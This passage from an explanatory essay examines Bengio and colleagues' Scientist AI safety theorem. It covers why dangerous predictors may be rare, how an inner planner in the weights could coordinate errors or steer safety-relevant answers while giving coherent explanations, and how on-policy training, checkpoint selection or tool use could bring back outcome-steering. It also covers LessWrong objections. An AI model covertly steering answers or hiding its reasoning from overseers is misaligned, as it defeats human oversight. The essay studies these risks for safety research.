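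Another appendix offers a geometric reason to expect few dangerous predictors in a band. A predictor's deviations from the posterior form a vector with one dimension for each question. The loss sets the vector's length, and a dangerous predictor's vector points unusually far along the dimensions that matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely and 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter, those 100 account for 1 percent of the vector's squared length on average. The appendix's formula limits the chance that they account for 2 percent or more to about 3 in a billion. If 10,000 of a million dimensions matter, the limit is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

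A real network is far more likely to deviate in some directions than in others. Bengio and colleagues warn that the advantage can collapse if harmful deviations are in directions common among networks with the same loss.

### One mechanism, many errors

Learned look-ahead suggests how a predictor's errors could share a cause. In Leela, the attention head L12H12 carries information about later moves in many positions and at several depths, so the network doesn't need a separate mechanism for each position. Similarly, if one predictor in a million in a loss band treated any reply with a warm tone as safe, that one mistake could produce all 10,000 errors. The dangerous share would then be about one in a million, and adding more users would hardly reduce it.

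A blanket mistake of this kind isn't hidden agency, but a planner inside the network could coordinate errors just as easily. If it could work out whether approving one reply served some end, it could do the same for thousands. The predictor is stateless by design, so it keeps no memory between questions and can't carry out schemes that depend on remembering earlier answers. But a rule stored in the weights applies to every question without any memory.

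Training should remove a widespread mistake, because Bengio and colleagues require it to give safety questions a minimum weight. It has less effect on a mechanism that is rarely active. If the probability of harm is 20 percent and the predictor reports 1 percent, the average log loss on that question rises by about 0.43, which is a strong signal. But if only one training question in a million activates the mechanism, the loss over all questions rises by about 0.0000004, so a network with the mechanism would have almost the same loss as one without it.

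Training may also favor planning circuits even though it never rewards steering. Some networks trained to predict already plan when planning helps them answer, and a network that predicts companies, governments or other AI systems would benefit from circuits that work out which actions serve a goal. R_shell describes what would happen if developers drew random networks until one had a low enough loss. If planning is the easiest way to answer the hard questions, many of the networks they accepted would contain planners. Such a network might become dangerous after only a small change that connects the planner's result to the network's own choice of answer.

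The main reply is that nothing in training rewards that connection. Using a planning circuit to forecast what a company will do can lower the loss, but using it to choose an answer for its effects raises the loss whenever the answer departs from the posterior. This is a good reason to think training won't build a steering system directly. The reason is weaker where steering doesn't raise the loss, as in the example of the moving number, where many forecasts would come true. In such cases, the design relies on ordinary code around the predictor to choose between forecasts by explicit criteria that people can audit.

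Bengio and colleagues argue that once the reward for consequences is gone, training can favor dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations with things the optimizer responds to, such as gradients. They expect the logarithm of C_bad to grow with the number of independent errors that the harm requires. If that logarithm were 10,000 in the chatbot example, C_bad would be about 10⁴³⁴³, and the bound would still be negligible, at about 10⁻¹⁵⁶⁵⁷. If one mechanism produces all the errors, C_bad may be much smaller, but a much smaller increase would also be enough to matter. For example, a thousandfold increase would turn a share of one in a million into one in a thousand.

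The starting point of training also matters. A pretrained language model has already learned to imitate people's goals and strategies, so networks near it may be dangerous more often than random ones. The paper specifies that the predictor does not start from such a model, although it suggests experiments that do.

The predictor can support its answers with readable statements, but these may leave out some of what its activations represent. Bengio and colleagues accept the remaining concern that an inner optimizer in the weights could give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such an optimizer would either show up in the explanations or have to sustain coordinated errors of a kind the theorem makes improbable. This reply is only as strong as the argument that R_shell and C_bad are small.

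The paper proposes some tests of these assumptions. Researchers could train networks from many random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though finding none wouldn't prove it. Researchers could also check whether gradients or other information available to the optimizer predict which networks are dangerous. To test the worry about look-ahead more directly, they could compare networks that have learned planning circuits with equally accurate ones that haven't.

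### How feedback could return

The theorem covers a single predictor that learns from one fixed dataset. Developers could bring feedback back in several ways, sometimes without meaning to.

The pressure to steer outcomes could return most directly through on-policy training, in which the predictor gives answers, the world responds, and training adjusts the weights according to the results. The paper says this would reintroduce the pressure its design is meant to exclude. But there may be strong demand for systems that act. Bengio told Wiblin that an honest predictor can guide actions if someone asks how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. He said modifying the predictor's training could provide the same kind of guarantee for an agent, but the 2026 paper doesn't cover agents.

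Choosing checkpoints by their results after release can create pressure to steer outcomes in a subtler way. Suppose developers release two checkpoints, each trained only on fixed data, and keep the one whose forecasts turn out to be more accurate. As in the bank example, a forecast that makes an event nearly certain can score better than one that leaves the outcome open, so the developers could keep the checkpoint that causes what it predicts. Choosing between whole designs this way would have a similar effect. The paper therefore requires developers to choose checkpoints using only the fixed data.

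The design allows later datasets to include records of the system's effects. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes, and a first version of the predictor forecasts more crime in the northern one. Police patrol more heavily there and record 60 crimes in the north but only 30 in the south. If a second version treated these figures as the true totals, it would estimate that the north has twice as much crime, and its forecasts would keep the patrols there. Contextualization should help, because the dataset would label the figures only as crimes that police recorded. The dataset would also need to include the earlier forecast and the extra patrols, so that the predictor could adjust for their effect on the figures.

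In this example, nobody selected either version for sending patrols north, so the data drift without any pressure to steer. AlphaZero's loop also works across rounds, since each update uses games that are already over. The more often developers retrain a predictor on the effects of its earlier versions, the more the process resembles self-play. If they also kept the versions with the best results, they would add the preference for outcomes that this example lacks.

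Learned tool use could restore feedback too, because a predictor that searches databases or runs code influences what information it receives. Bengio and colleagues allow tool calls that reduce the error on the current question, as long as the calls don't train the predictor to steer the world. If a learned component chooses the calls, its training should reward only a better fit to the original training objective. Even then, training could reinforce any call that improves the answers, whatever its side effects.

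| Setting | Do outputs change later training data? | Does anything select for results? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's self-play | Yes | Yes, the search and the game results |
| Leela's network, trained on stored searches | No | Only in the program that produced the records |
| Scientist AI, one training run | No | No |
| On-policy training on outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints chosen after release | Not necessarily | Yes, the developers' choice |
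| Later datasets with the system's effects | Yes | Not unless developers choose versions by results |
| Learned tool use | Yes, if training includes the calls | Depends on what counts as success |

### Objections from LessWrong

LessWrong critics of the 2025 Scientist AI papers have raised objections that also bear on the new theorem. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* (2025) argues that a system can't learn what causes what from correlations unless it also has causal assumptions or the freedom to act, so developers who let their systems experiment would stay ahead. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The post's author answered that a system relying on what people have written would be indexing knowledge rather than doing science.

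The objection is too strong, because a fixed dataset can include experiments that people have already run. The results of a randomized trial are evidence about causes no matter who conducted it. But the objection still applies to questions that nobody has tested. Scientist AI could suggest an experiment on such a question, and people could run it and add the results to the next dataset. The system's outputs would then influence its later training data, though slowly and with people deciding what to test.

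The post also warns that a system asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an AI agent. As with other requests for plans, the danger would come from following the answer.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the case for a predictor without goals holds in deployment only while nobody adds software that lets it pursue goals, and that no theorem about training can ensure that nobody will. Bengio and colleagues largely concede this. They want any agency to be in separate code that people can audit. They leave for future work the safety of agents built on the predictor and what happens when several predictors interact.

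In another LessWrong discussion, a critic objected that the 2025 proposal draws too sharp a line between agents and predictors, since a network that rates chess moves can easily be turned into a player. A defender of the approach replied that the risk lies on a spectrum, from a system that learns over years from a company's stock price and acts many times a second to one whose training depends only on its outputs and never on what they cause. The defender conceded that copying the outputs of a strongly goal-directed system could still create an agent, but didn't consider that case representative.

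Leela's network, which copied a search program, is close to that exception. A predictor trained on many records of skilled agents could be too, unless contextualization works as intended.

The critic agreed that the proposal would probably reduce agency but expected its safeguards to fail once systems became superhuman. Another commenter pointed out that a less agentic method might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra power might bring back some agency. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure the net effect.
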